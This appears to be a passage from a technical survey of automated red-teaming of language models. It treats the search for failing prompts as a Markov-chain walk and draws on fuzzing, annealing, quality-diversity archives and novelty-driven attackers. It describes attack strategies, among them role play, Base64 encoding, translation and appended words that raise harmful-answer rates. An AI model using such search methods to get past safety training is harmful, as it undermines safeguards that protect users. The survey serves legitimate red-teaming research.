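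A language model proposes each step by writing a new task that needs the same libraries and skills as the current one but differs in more than its names. The acceptance rule omits the proposal probabilities q, on the assumption that the model is as likely to turn task x into task y as y into x. Each walk has three burn-in steps followed by 32 sampling steps.

A walk this short must still depend on its starting point. In the rephrasing experiments from the last section, most walks were still producing new sentences after 450 steps. The proposal is also designed to preserve what made the seed fail. A request that led to a database weakness becomes another request about databases, not one about passwords or file uploads. The range of weaknesses comes from the 25 types on the list, and the walk turns each known failure into a set of similar ones.

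A random walk doesn't need to mix to produce good training material, since a biased collection of failures can evidently still be useful. Einstein and colleagues use the prompts from the walk to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's request. The best system prompt reduced weaknesses by up to 48% on new test prompts. On 203 tasks taken from real coding sessions, the share of answers that were both secure and functional rose by up to 13.5%.

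The random walk found new failing prompts up to twice as often as plain rephrasing did. But plain rephrasing always started from the original seed, while the walk rephrased its latest prompt and rejected some candidates. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Also testing a walk that accepted every candidate would have helped to do so.

A longer walk would matter if the goal were to learn which harmless prompts fail and how often. Einstein and colleagues say they aim to sample the full distribution of failing prompts for each weakness, but 35 steps from ten seeds give little reason to think they have done so. They report no check on convergence, and they measure how varied the generated code is but not how far the prompts spread from their seeds.

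### Readable prompts for a chosen answer

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) claims that its walk mixes well, but the evidence is weak. The walk looks for questions that make a small model give a chosen answer, such as "Roger Federer". Its target is the probability of the question times the probability of the answer given that question. This is the tilted distribution at T = 1, with the logarithm of the answer's probability as the score.

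At each step, the walk replaces, inserts or deletes one or two tokens. It produced clumsy but readable questions, while three gradient-based searches that started from random tokens mostly produced gibberish in several alphabets. A red team that cares about ordinary users would much prefer the readable questions.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues base their claim on averages over 371 questions. The average score levelled off, and two versions of the proposal reached the same level. But both versions started from questions a specially trained model had already written for the answer, and an average over 371 walks can level off while each walk is stuck in its own place. The walks accepted only about 2% of proposals, which the researchers take as a sign of precise local changes, but the rate would look the same if most walks were trapped.

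### Regrowing a completion

Dorman and colleagues run their walk over completions by TinyStories-8M, the small model trained on children's stories. The prompt is the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, and each state is a 100-token completion. One score is a standard readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. Text that only an adult could read counts as a failure for this model. The other score is the completion's log probability.

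Letting the model regrow the text after a random cut makes the Metropolis–Hastings ratio very simple. The model's probability for the new ending appears once in the target and once in the proposal, so it cancels, and the same happens with the old ending. The walk accepts a completion x′ in place of x with probability

min(1, exp((s(x′) − s(x))/T)).

The tester therefore only has to run the model and score its answers, which is possible through an ordinary public interface.

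The method rarely changes the start of the text. Only one cut in a hundred can change the first token, and that cut also discards the other 99 tokens. The new text will usually be a typical story with a typical score, so a strongly tilted walk will reject it. The first words effectively stop changing early on, and the walk explores only the endings that fit them.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the same kind of move on models with up to 7 billion parameters to find more probable answers to mathematics and coding problems. They say the main drawback of such methods is that mixing could take exponentially long. To address this, they build the answer in blocks and run several steps of the walk on each partial answer before extending it, so that early words can change while little text depends on them. The answers were nearly as good as those of models trained by reinforcement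 learning, and sometimes better. This shows that the samples are useful, but it doesn't establish that the walk has mixed.

### Annealing and combining runs

Dorman and colleagues use annealing, increasing the tilt gradually. Each walk spends 40,000 steps at a mild tilt, then continues from its last completion at a slightly stronger one, and so on through ten strengths. Neighbouring tilted distributions are similar, so the walk starts each stage close to the distribution it needs to sample. A walk that went straight to the strongest tilt would start from a typical story and might get stuck on the first unusual one it found. The walks also run in the opposite direction, towards very simple text.

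Samples from every stage are useful because they can be combined. The strongest tilt produces the rare completions but hardly any ordinary ones to compare them with. Dorman and colleagues pool the samples from all stages with 200,000 ordinary completions and treat the pool as draws from one mixture of distributions. They weight each completion in proportion to its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the mixture.

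That calculation needs the normalizing sum for every tilt, and none is known in advance. But the pooled samples give an estimate of each sum if the others are known, so a computer can solve for all of them together. This works only if neighbouring tilts produce some of the same kinds of completion. Otherwise nothing links the strongest tilt to the ordinary distribution, and the estimated rates have no common scale.

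For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million ordinary completions, using about as many tokens as the walks because each step of a walk regenerates only half a completion on average. These direct samples contained few or no examples of the most extreme scores. The combined walks reached densities orders of magnitude smaller, with narrower confidence intervals in the tails. They also found text much harder to read than anything in the training data, including a story that turns into dozens of repetitions of "ru".

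Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of the steps at each tilt as burn-in. They tested for convergence with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between walks with the variation within them, and dropped every tilt where it was 1.1 or more. About 7 million of the 8 million completions remained. The walks did not always converge. Those with a strong tilt towards unreadable text often got stuck in repetitive completions and never escaped.

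As another check, Dorman and colleagues compared the full results with those from the first half of each run. In the tails, some estimates changed by almost as much as their own value. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but might change substantially with more steps.

They also compared these changes with the confidence intervals to decide how to use more computing time. Running more walks averages out the random differences between walks but doesn't remove the bias that comes from walks being too short. Longer walks reduce both. The changes were about half the width of the confidence intervals or slightly less, so bias was a large part of the total error, and longer walks looked like the better use of the time.

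This is consistent with the case for many varied seeds, which help when one of them may land in the right region. But Dorman and colleagues start from typical completions, which are many steps away from the rare ones they want.

### Parallel tempering

Annealing gets a walk into the rare region but doesn't help it out again. Dorman and colleagues suggest parallel tempering as a solution, though they did not try it. Several walks run at once, each at its own temperature, and now and then two of them propose to swap their current states. They accept with probability

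min(1, exp((1/T_cold − 1/T_warm)(s_warm − s_cold))),

where s_cold and s_warm are the scores of the states that the colder and the warmer walk hold before the swap. This rule leaves the stationary distribution of every walk unchanged.

In the earlier example of a barrier of height 5, a cold walk at T = 0.25 can be paired with a warm one at T = 1. If the warm walk crosses the barrier and finds a state that scores as high as the cold walk's, the swap always succeeds, and the cold walk reaches the other side without climbing the barrier. If the warm state scores one point less, the swap succeeds 5% of the time. If it scores five points less, the swap succeeds about once in three million tries, so a tester usually needs several temperatures between the two.

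Each extra temperature requires more model calls, but the warmer walks also contribute samples that the tester can combine as before. The method still can't cross barriers that come from p, so the warmest walk should have both a mild tilt and a good way to move around ordinary prompts. It could even draw each state independently from p, which would work like a restart whose results pass to the colder walks.

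### Tilting without a walk

Another way to avoid slow mixing is to train a model to produce the rare failure often, draw independent responses from it, and correct for the training with importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes this approach and warns that the training can concentrate on a few easily found failures. The estimate then has the same flaw as one from a trapped walk. The corrections also multiply over the length of the response. If the trained model gives each token a probability 5% too high, the error grows to a factor of about 130 after 100 tokens.

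In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead draw every token from the original model. They generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy some and drop others so that each group has about the same number. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look dangerous. The method might continue 500 copies drawn from those 10, each with a weight of 0.01/500, and 500 drawn from the other 990, each with a weight of 0.99/500.

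Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is right on average for any number of responses and any way of sorting them, though bad sorting makes it noisy. The method needs no burn-in, whereas a walk that stops before it has mixed generally gives a biased estimate.

But this method relies on the model writing its response from left to right, with known probabilities at every token. It measures how often one fixed prompt leads to a bad response, so a tester still has to search for the prompts that do.

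## Searching on purpose for seldom-reached regions

The walks in the last section sample from a target the tester chose in advance, and they hardly use the record of where they have been. A tester can also use that record to steer the search towards something new. "New" can mean that the search has seldom visited a region, that a failure is unlike the earlier ones, or that the search has crossed a bottleneck. Researchers tend to call a method better exploration whichever of these it aims for.

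### Seldom visited, unlike and separated

A seldom-visited region need not be separated. For example, a walk on a large complete graph rarely visits any given vertex, although that vertex is always at most one step away. A failure unlike all earlier ones need not be separated either. Changing one word turns a question about how to sharpen a knife into one about how to sharpen a photo, and the two need completely different answers. Conversely, a French prompt has the same meaning as its English translation, so a measure of meaning that covers both languages puts them close together. But a walk that changes one word at a time may never get from one to the other, and a reward for new meanings does not favor switching languages.

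Counting visits can sometimes get a search through a bottleneck. Suppose a tester on the dumbbell always moves to the neighbour with the fewest visits so far and breaks ties at random. The search goes through all 1,000 vertices on its side once. When it reaches the bridge a second time, the only unvisited neighbour is the vertex at the other end. The search therefore crosses within 2,000 steps, whereas a random walk takes about a million.

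This works because the tester can list every neighbour and has already visited most of them. A long prompt can have about 100 million neighbours, nearly all with a count of zero, so the same rule would choose almost at random. Counts become useful there only once the tester has sorted prompts into a manageable number of groups.

To show that a search crossed a bottleneck, an experiment must find that a plain walk with the same edits and number of steps fails to reach the region, while independent draws reach it easily. If independent draws fail too, the region is rare, and the search may have succeeded only by making the region more likely.

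### Program paths as states

The Markov view of such searches is most developed in software testing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly changed inputs to make it crash. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, starts from one or more input files, called seeds. It flips bits in a seed, changes its bytes by small amounts, or deletes and inserts blocks of bytes, then runs the program on the result. Extra instructions in the program record which jumps the program made between blocks of code and roughly how often. This record identifies the input's path through the program. If the path is new, AFL keeps the input as another seed; otherwise, it discards it.

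*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) models this process as a chain whose states are program paths. The transition probability p_ij is the chance that a random change to the seed for path i produces an input that takes path j.

Two inputs on the same path can have very different chances of leading to another path, so the path alone doesn't determine the transition probabilities. Böhme and colleagues handle this by using the one seed that AFL kept for each path to represent the whole path. AFL has no seed for a path it hasn't found yet, so they assume that a move from that path to a known one is as likely as the reverse. Each discovery changes the chain and its stationary distribution, but they argue informally that these distributions stabilize as new paths become scarce.

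Inputs are distributed extremely unevenly across paths. After AFL had run for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, 30% of the paths had come up only once, while 10% had come up between 1,000 and 100,000 times each. The inputs that follow the common paths are often invalid files that the program rejects.

### How much effort each seed gets

The energy of a seed is the number of changed inputs that the fuzzer makes from it before moving on. If a change to seed i leads to a new path j with probability p_ij, finding j takes 1/p_ij changes on average. An ideal fuzzer would give the seed about this much energy, but nobody knows p_ij in advance. AFL gives a seed roughly the same energy every time, often 80,000 inputs, which can be far too much or far too little.

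AFLFast, the version of AFL that Böhme and colleagues built, uses the rule

energy of seed i = min((α(i)/β) · 2^s(i) / f(i), M).

Here s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, f(i) is the number of inputs that have taken path i, α(i) is AFL's own rating of the seed, β is a constant and M is an upper limit. The energy starts low and tends to double each time the fuzzer returns to the seed, so it approaches the amount needed without much waste. Dividing by f(i) makes the energy inversely proportional to the path's estimated stationary probability, so the fuzzer gives little energy to paths that inputs often take anyway. The estimate is rough because f(i) also depends on which seeds the fuzzer chose.

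### A program that crashes on one word

Böhme and colleagues illustrate the rule with a program that reads four characters, checks them one after another, and crashes only on the word "bad!". Each character has 256 possible values, so there are 2^32 possible words, and random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average.

The fuzzer picks one of the four positions and puts a random character there. A change corrects a wrong first letter with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. The program then passes its first check and takes a new path, so the fuzzer keeps the word as a seed. Each of the other three characters also takes 1,024 changes on average, for a total of 4,096. This assumes that the fuzzer always works on its newest seed and moves on as soon as it finds the next path. If it makes 65,536 inputs from every seed, it needs 64 times as many inputs in total.

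| Search | Inputs before the crash |
|---|---|
| Random words | 2^32, about 4.3 billion |
| Keeping partial progress, 65,536 inputs per seed | 2^18, about 262,000 |
| Keeping partial progress, ideal energy | 2^12, about 4,100 |

Keeping partial progress saves a factor of about 16,000, and better use of energy saves another 64.

None of this comes from better mixing. If the fuzzer accepted every change and kept no seeds, it would be the earlier uniform walk on text, with four positions. That walk mixes in at most 12 steps but still needs about 4.3 billion to find the crash. The crashing word is rare but well connected to the rest of the space, since a random change moves the walk off it with probability 255/256.

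The saving depends on how the program checks the word. If it compared all four characters at once, it would follow the same path for a word with three correct characters as for any other wrong word. The fuzzer would have no partial progress to keep, and would do no better than guessing words at random.

### When rapid mixing is a problem

Böhme and colleagues call the rapid mixing of these chains "most unfortunate". Their illustration uses a program that reads image files. A random change to a valid file has a 90% chance of producing a file that the program rejects, and a random change to a rejected file has a 99.999% chance of producing another rejected file.

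If we treat valid and rejected files as two states, the chain is within 0.1 of its stationary distribution after one step from either, so by the usual standard it has mixed. But only about one file in 90,000 is valid under that distribution. A walk that starts from a valid file will probably move to a rejected one on its first step and then need 100,000 steps on average to find another valid file. A fuzzer that keeps returning to the original file finds a new valid one every ten tries on average.

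A tester with a good seed therefore wants the search to keep depending on that seed. The same should hold for a red team that has a prompt close to failure. Slow mixing can help in both cases, although it is harmful when the search starts in the wrong place.

### What AFLFast found

Böhme and colleagues compared the two fuzzers on GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, starting each run from an empty file. In eight 24-hour runs on nm, one of these tools, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. AFL found six of the nine, taking about seven times as long on average, and missed the other three in every run. On three of the six tools tested, neither fuzzer found a crash within six hours.

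Collaborators preparing for a hacking contest also ran both fuzzers on its 150 practice programs. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. It found seven errors that AFL missed but missed four that AFL found.

The best schedule depends on how long the tester can wait. A schedule with low, constant energy found the most crashes at first, because the fuzzer moved quickly from seed to seed. After 24 hours, it had fallen behind every other schedule except AFL's own.

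AFLFast's schedule speeds up the search, but AFLFast makes the same random changes as AFL, so it can't reach any path from a given seed that AFL couldn't. Böhme and colleagues accept this and expect that, given more time, AFL would also find the three vulnerabilities it missed.

In the dumbbell, the schedule wouldn't even make crossing faster. All vertices on one side have almost the same stationary probability, so the schedule spreads its energy evenly over them. One change in 1,000 then starts from the bridge, and one in 1,000 of those crosses it, so crossing takes about a million changes, as it does for a random walk. The tester who counted visits did far better because she could choose where to go next, whereas a fuzzer can choose only where to start. But the fuzzer keeps the first input that gets across, so it never has to cross again.

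### Adding shortcuts

Changing the proposal can help in some cases where changing the schedule can't. In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) add moves to the graph for agents that explore a space, such as a maze, without knowing where the reward is. Such an agent moves much like a random walk at first, so a shorter cover time should help it find the reward sooner.

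Their method uses an eigenvector much like the one that reveals sparse cuts. It finds the two states where this eigenvector is largest and smallest, which usually lie at opposite ends of the graph, and gives the agent a shortcut between them in both directions. It then recomputes the eigenvector for the new graph and repeats. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) points out that a related method can produce many shortcuts in a single round, while this one needs several rounds, though each takes less computation.

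In a grid of four rooms, adding eight shortcuts reduced the expected cover time from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0. The graph's algebraic connectivity, a close relative of the spectral gap, nearly tripled. The cover time changed by much less, partly because a random walk takes at least about n log n steps to visit all n states of any graph. The 672.0 figure also counts each shortcut as one step, although the agent has to walk the whole route. For a red team, a comparable shortcut might be a request to translate the whole prompt into French, which does take only one step.

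Adding edges can also lengthen the cover time. The cover time of a simple path of n vertices grows in proportion to n². If we join every pair of vertices in one half of the path, it grows in proportion to n³, because a walk on the other half keeps returning to the densely connected half and takes a long time to leave it. Jinnai and colleagues therefore work with an upper bound on the cover time that depends on the connectivity. This approach is also limited, because no single shortcut improves the connectivity of a ring.

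A shortcut helps less when the agent has many other moves to choose from. Adding eight shortcuts across the dumbbell would give it nine bridges and reduce the crossing time from a million steps to about 110,000. The crossing would still be slow because each vertex has 999 other edges. In the grid, each place has at most four other moves, so the agent takes a shortcut far more often.

Jinnai and colleagues assume that the agent either has the graph or can learn it, that every state is reachable from every other, and that moves work in both directions. In some experiments, the agent had to build the graph as it explored. In a large maze, agents with shortcuts reliably found the goal, while an agent without them could not. Jumping to the far end of the explored region evidently helps an agent explore further.

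These are real crossings, since the four rooms connect only through narrow openings. But a shortcut joins only places the agent already knows, so an agent that had spent 10,000 steps on the left of the dumbbell would add all its shortcuts there. A red team has the further difficulty that prompts don't come with a map.

### Archives of the best find per category

A language model runs almost the same sequence of computations for every prompt, so a red team has no distinct program paths to count. Most methods instead group prompts by what the user asks for and how they ask.

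Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, keeps a grid of attack prompts, with the kind of harm on one axis and the style of attack on the other. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), each cell holds a prompt optimized for that combination, and repeated mutations fill the grid with increasingly effective prompts. Two successors to Rainbow Teaming are Ferret, which ranks prompts by effectiveness, and Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of earlier prompts. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the same kind of grid to agents that use tools, and checks whether their whole sequence of actions leads to harm.

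Like a fuzzer, an archive keeps partial progress. It can keep a weak prompt that a strongly tilted walk would reject, if that prompt is the best in its cell. If the prompts between two kinds of failure fall into their own cells, the archive could let a search cross a barrier that would stop the walk.

The usual measures of success don't test whether a search reaches regions that a walk starting elsewhere would miss. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combine 14 kinds of harm with 11 styles to make 154 cells. They define coverage as the share of cells that contain a prompt, and report that their method improves it by about 28% over earlier ones. But they give each attacker model a target cell and reward it for harmful responses that judge models assign to that cell. Even if the attacker fills its cell, a walk starting from other cells might have reached it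 too.

The grid also determines which attacks can count as new. The 11 styles include slang, misspellings and role play, but no foreign languages and no encodings such as Base64. A search could fill all 154 cells and still miss a failure that occurs only in French. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by encoding as well as by strategy. It searches over named strategies instead of the text itself, which makes the search space smaller but produces attacks that people can understand.

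Coverage is also a coarse measure. It counts a cell as full after one prompt, even one with a low score, although a vast number of other prompts may belong in that cell. Wang and colleagues partly make up for this with a second measure that adds up the scores.

### Groups that form during the search

A tester can group similar prompts during the search instead of using a fixed grid. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) call these groups species and choose the parents of new prompts from them. They compare two measures of similarity: the distance between embeddings and a model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. They also compare forming groups around a leading prompt with forming them by chains, in which each prompt has to resemble only its neighbours.

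The choice of similarity measure strongly affects which prompts are connected. In a collection of 3,139 prompts, chains based on implication put 61% of the prompts into one group. Chains based on embeddings put 11% into one group, even though more pairs of prompts counted as similar. Two prompts can therefore be far apart by one measure but linked by a chain under the other, so an apparent bottleneck between them may come from the measure.

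Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times against a small Llama model, with 2,000 prompts per run. Chains based on embeddings ended with a median of 55 groups, and chains based on implication ended with 2. Both reached a median score of 0.80 for their best 50 prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without groups. Groups around leaders scored 0.69 and 0.63, but the runs varied too much to show that chains are better. The best prompts became less diverse over time in every combination, so having more groups did not reliably lead to more varied prompts.

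The groups affected which topics survived. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the 21 groups from embedding chains covered 20 topics. With implication chains, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts in the same range came from a single seed. But all runs started from the same 50 prompts, which also supplied the topic labels, so a search that covers 20 of these topics has kept the variety it started with. That is useful, but it doesn't require moving from one region to another.

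### Novelty rewards and a victim that changes

Novelty rewards directly encourage the attacker to find failures unlike those it has already found. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for prompts whose embeddings are far from those of its previous prompts. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that prompts can score well on this measure and still all fall into one category of harm. In the examples they give, the attacker trained with a novelty reward only asks slightly different questions about weaknesses in computer networks.

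They found a similar problem with GFlowNets, a training method that should make the attacker produce prompts according to a tilted distribution, with the expected harmfulness of the response as the score. If the training worked perfectly, the attacker would supply independent draws from that distribution, and mixing would no longer matter. But the attacker learns from its own prompts, so a kind of failure that it never comes across has no effect on its training. The printed examples from this attacker are all about finding somebody's home or current location.

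Active Attacks periodically trains the victim to refuse the prompts found so far, then resets the attacker to its original state and lets it start again. After five rounds, the variety of prompts stopped growing. Yun and colleagues report that the method reached 6 of the 11 categories of harm, while the earlier methods each settled on one. They support these counts only with example prompts, but plots also show that two prompts from Active Attacks fall into different categories more often than two from the earlier methods.

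Two further results suggest that the wider range is real. When the researchers trained a victim only on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts, 31% of the prompts from Active Attacks still succeeded against it. When they trained a victim on the Active Attacks prompts instead, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded. Although the Active Attacks search ran largely on altered victims, about 89% of its prompts also worked on the original ones, averaged over four models, so most of these failures existed before the researchers altered the victims.

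The attacker may not have crossed a bottleneck to reach the harder categories. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds in an easy category and one in 1,000 in a harder one. The attacker will see about 100 easy successes for each hard one and will soon specialize in the easy category. If the victim learns to refuse those prompts, only the hard successes are left to learn from. The attacker starts each round from the same original model, so it can evidently reach the harder categories from there. This looks more like competition between a common region and a rare one than a barrier between them, though the experiment doesn't settle the question.

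Like GPT-Red's self-play, Active Attacks requires the ability to train the victim, which outside testers usually don't have.

### Different responses to the same prompt

In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) keep the prompt fixed and look for unusual responses. They start 1,024 responses to the same harmful request and pause after 64 tokens. From these they pick 256 that are probable and differ in meaning. They extend these, narrow them down to 64 in the same way, and complete those. Refusals tend to resemble each other, while harmful answers usually differ from them in meaning, so the selection removes mostly refusals.

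The researchers tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. With 64 selected responses, they found at least one harmful answer for 96% of the requests on average, compared with 70% for 64 independent draws. For every model and benchmark, the selected responses reached at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 complete independent draws. In timing tests on two models, the selection took between 8% and 29% as long as those 1,024 draws.

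The comparison with 1,024 draws shows that these failures are mostly rare, with no sign of separation. If one response in 300 is harmful, 64 independent draws have about a 19% chance of including one, and 1,024 draws have about a 97% chance. The method begins with 1,024 ordinary draws, so it saves time mainly by not completing hundreds of similar refusals. Unlike the weighted ensemble method in the last section, it keeps no weights, so it can't estimate how rare the failures are.

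The variety is still useful for repairing a model. Hajra and colleagues trained one model to avoid the harmful responses they had found, then sampled 64 new responses to each request. Training on the selected responses reduced the share of requests with a harmful answer from 75% to 24%, compared with 36% after training on responses from independent draws.

When failures are rarer still, changing the prompt can be much more effective than selecting among responses. On one benchmark, 64 independent draws from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a harmful answer to 15% of the requests. The selection method did so for 43%, and even 1,024 independent draws for only 56%. When Hajra and colleagues added the same two words to the end of every request, 64 independent draws reached 99% and the selection method 100%, so selecting for variety gave almost no advantage. If a tester's proposal could append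 two words to a request, the search could reach these failures in one step.

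## Prompts have no given neighbours

A tester whose proposal can append two words is one step away from failures that another tester might never reach. This raises an objection to treating red-teaming as a random walk at all:

1. A mixing time belongs to a Markov chain.
2. A Markov chain needs a rule that gives the probability of every move.
3. Prompts come without such a rule, so the tester has to supply one.
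4. "Poorly connected" therefore describes the prompts together with the tester's proposal and acceptance rule, and says nothing about the AI system alone.

Unlike the dumbbell, a set of prompts comes with no edges. Users don't supply any either, since they mostly write what they need instead of editing somebody else's prompt. The system determines which prompts fail, and it affects the moves if the acceptance rule depends on its responses, but the tester still has to define most of the graph.

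The same point appears in earlier work on evolutionary computation, which searches by changing and recombining candidate solutions. Researchers in the field picture a problem as a landscape whose height is the quality of each solution. In a 1995 doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, Terry Jones argued that every search operator has its own landscape, because the operator determines which solutions are neighbours. Jones's model of a landscape includes the probability of each move. In *One Operator, One Landscape*, Jones also separates the structure of a landscape from the way a search navigates it. In red-teaming, the proposal determines the structure and the acceptance rule determines how the search navigates it, and the mixing time depends on both.

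Peter Stadler, who studies landscapes in biology and optimization, likewise writes that the search process determines the geometry of the space. He adds that neighbours of equal fitness can be the main influence on how evolution proceeds. A red team has a similar problem when nearly every edit to a prompt gets the same refusal, because it has many edits to try and no reason to prefer any of them.

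### The same failures, 12 steps or a million steps away

Suppose half of all prompts are English and half are Welsh, and the system fails on half of the Welsh prompts and none of the English ones. The failure set A then has probability π(A) = 1/4. At each step, the walk switches language with probability s, then draws a new prompt in the current language.

Let e be the expected number of steps to a failure from an English prompt, and w the expected number from a Welsh prompt that works. Half of the Welsh prompts fail, so

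e = 1 + (1 − s)e + s·w/2 and w = 1 + (1 − s)w/2 + s·e.

The solution is w = 4 and e = 1/s + 2. A walk that starts in English takes 12 steps on average to find a failure when s = 0.1, and 1,000,002 when s is one in a million. The mixing time rises from 4 steps to about 347,000. The prompts, the failures and π are the same in both cases, so independent draws from π still take four attempts on average to find a failure.

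A walk that switches language at every step needs 3 steps, one fewer than independent draws, but it never mixes because it keeps alternating between the languages.

The acceptance rule can create the same bottleneck. Suppose the proposal switches language one time in ten, but the tester accepts only one in 100,000 of these switches, in both directions. This leaves π unchanged, and the search from English again takes about a million steps.

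### What each kind of change connects

| Change to the prompt | Puts one step apart | Cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one token | Prompts that differ in a word, even if their meanings are unrelated | Translations and most rewordings |
| Paraphrase with a model | Different wordings of one request | Requests with another meaning |
| Move to a near neighbour in an embedding | Prompts that the embedding places close together | Prompts it places far apart, and any outside the tester's collection |
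| Change strategy | One request in different disguises, such as role play or Base64 | Small changes of wording within a strategy |

A walk that changes one token at a time can get from the question about sharpening a knife to the one about sharpening a photo in one step, but no number of faithful paraphrases leads from one to the other. One call to a translator turns an English request into a Welsh one, which a walk on single tokens may never reach.

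Adjacency is also a matter of degree. *BayesPO* (2026) describes a walk that uses the model's gradients to draw new words for all positions of a prompt at once. A parameter controls the step size. The walk can jump to very distant prompts of the same length, but most of those jumps have tiny probabilities, so in practice it stays local.

A large change doesn't guarantee exploration. Wang and colleagues, who found that models alternated between two versions of a text when paraphrasing repeatedly, also tested translation back and forth. On a scale where 1 means that each text is identical to the one two rounds earlier, translation scored 0.87 and paraphrasing 0.80. Each translation changes the language, but translating back produces almost the same text. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered the paraphrasing score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words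 lowered it to 0.62. The instruction also matters. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reports that earlier work found that repeated paraphrasing can draw meanings together, while repeated negation can spread them apart.

Embeddings still leave choices to the tester, though they seem to offer a more natural notion of distance. *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) compares two collections of prompts that ask a small model to find errors in statements. The first has all 1,024 combinations of ten kinds of error inserted into a fixed sentence. The second has 1,000 prompts from a search that rewards novelty. In the first, nearby prompts had similar accuracy, and the similarity faded smoothly with distance, while in the second, the correlation in accuracy peaked at intermediate distances. Hintze concludes that the landscape is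 "not an intrinsic property of the task domain".

The graph a walk moves on depends heavily on the threshold distance within which two prompts count as neighbours. Distances between prompts run from 0.002 to 0.385 in the fixed-sentence collection and from 0.102 to 1.225 in the novelty-search collection. With a threshold of 0.1, the novelty-search collection has no edges. With a threshold of 0.4, the fixed-sentence collection is a complete graph and has no bottleneck. The two collections also contain different prompts, so this comparison is weaker evidence for Terry Jones's point than one that changed only the operator.

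*SAGE* (2026) points out that prompts that use the same strategy cluster in embedding space and tend to have similar accuracy, which can produce spurious negative correlations between distant prompts. A tester could then mistake a difference between strategies for a rugged landscape.

Many embedding graphs connect each prompt to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, such as ten, and this relation need not be mutual. A lone Welsh prompt among thousands of English ones has ten English neighbours, but it may not be among the ten nearest neighbours of any English prompt. In that case, a walk on the graph can leave the Welsh prompt but never enter it.

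### Several proposals with one target

An experiment has to keep the target fixed to isolate the effect of the proposal. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model with 8 billion parameters that has to write text in a strict format, such as test scripts for a database. The target is the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts. Only 2 of 500 ordinary draws were valid. Blocking every token that would break the format makes all texts valid but distorts their probabilities, a distortion that a Metropolis–Hastings walk can correct.

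At each step, the walk keeps the beginning of the current text and rewrites the rest under the same blocking. The researchers tried choosing the cut uniformly, choosing it more often where the model was uncertain, and always starting over. They measured the divergence from the target on a set of benchmark problems. In a separate test, they gave 100 texts from each method to a fuzzer as seeds and measured the share of the program's branches that it reached in an hour. All results are for ten steps:

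| Proposal | Reduction in divergence | Database branches reached | XML parser branches reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walk | – | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Uniform cut | 2.1 times | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| Cut where the model is uncertain | 2.4 times | 33.7% | 12.8% |
| Start over | 5.1 times | 32.4% | 12.0% |

Starting over converged fastest of the three walks, though it uses the current text only to decide whether to accept the new one. But its seeds reached the fewest branches. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that variants of one text may suit a fuzzer better. The proposal that best approximates a target is apparently not always the one that finds the most. However, the differences among the walks are small, the experiment covers only one model and two programs, and the divergences are only estimates from observed samples.

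The proof of convergence requires the walk to have some chance of starting over. If the walk always kept the first token, it could never move between texts with different first tokens.

Fresh draws work well when the generator roughly matches the target. Suppose π gives no text more than M times the probability that the generator gives it. The acceptance rule then ensures that

P(x, y) ≥ π(y)/M

for all x and y, so each step does at least as well as a restart from π with probability 1/M. By the earlier argument for restarts, a walk with M = 1,000 mixes within 1,386 steps, however many texts there are. But M is large if the generator neglects something that π favours. A generator that writes Welsh one time in a million, for a target that is half Welsh, has an M of at least 500,000.

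Researchers who run such walks know about this dependence. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) attributes slow mixing to poor proposals and starting points as well as to the size of the space.

### Where real searches depart from the theory

Even a tester who states the proposal may not have a chain to which the theorems apply.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule needs the probability of each change and of its reverse. When a language model rewrites the whole prompt, testers often lack these. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, use a walk of rewrites to find mathematics problems that a model answers inconsistently, as training material. They omit the correction for unequal probabilities because they cannot compute it, and they concede that running the walk longer would not give exact samples from the target. (SecureForge assumes that the probabilities are equal.)

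In the two-language example, suppose a rewriter turns English prompts into Welsh one time in 100 and Welsh prompts into English one time in 10. A tester who accepts every change will spend 1/11 of the time in Welsh and measure a failure rate of 4.5% instead of 25%. The correction would restore the 25%, but it requires the missing probabilities. Their absence hardly affects the search, which takes 111 steps from English without the correction and about 102 with it.

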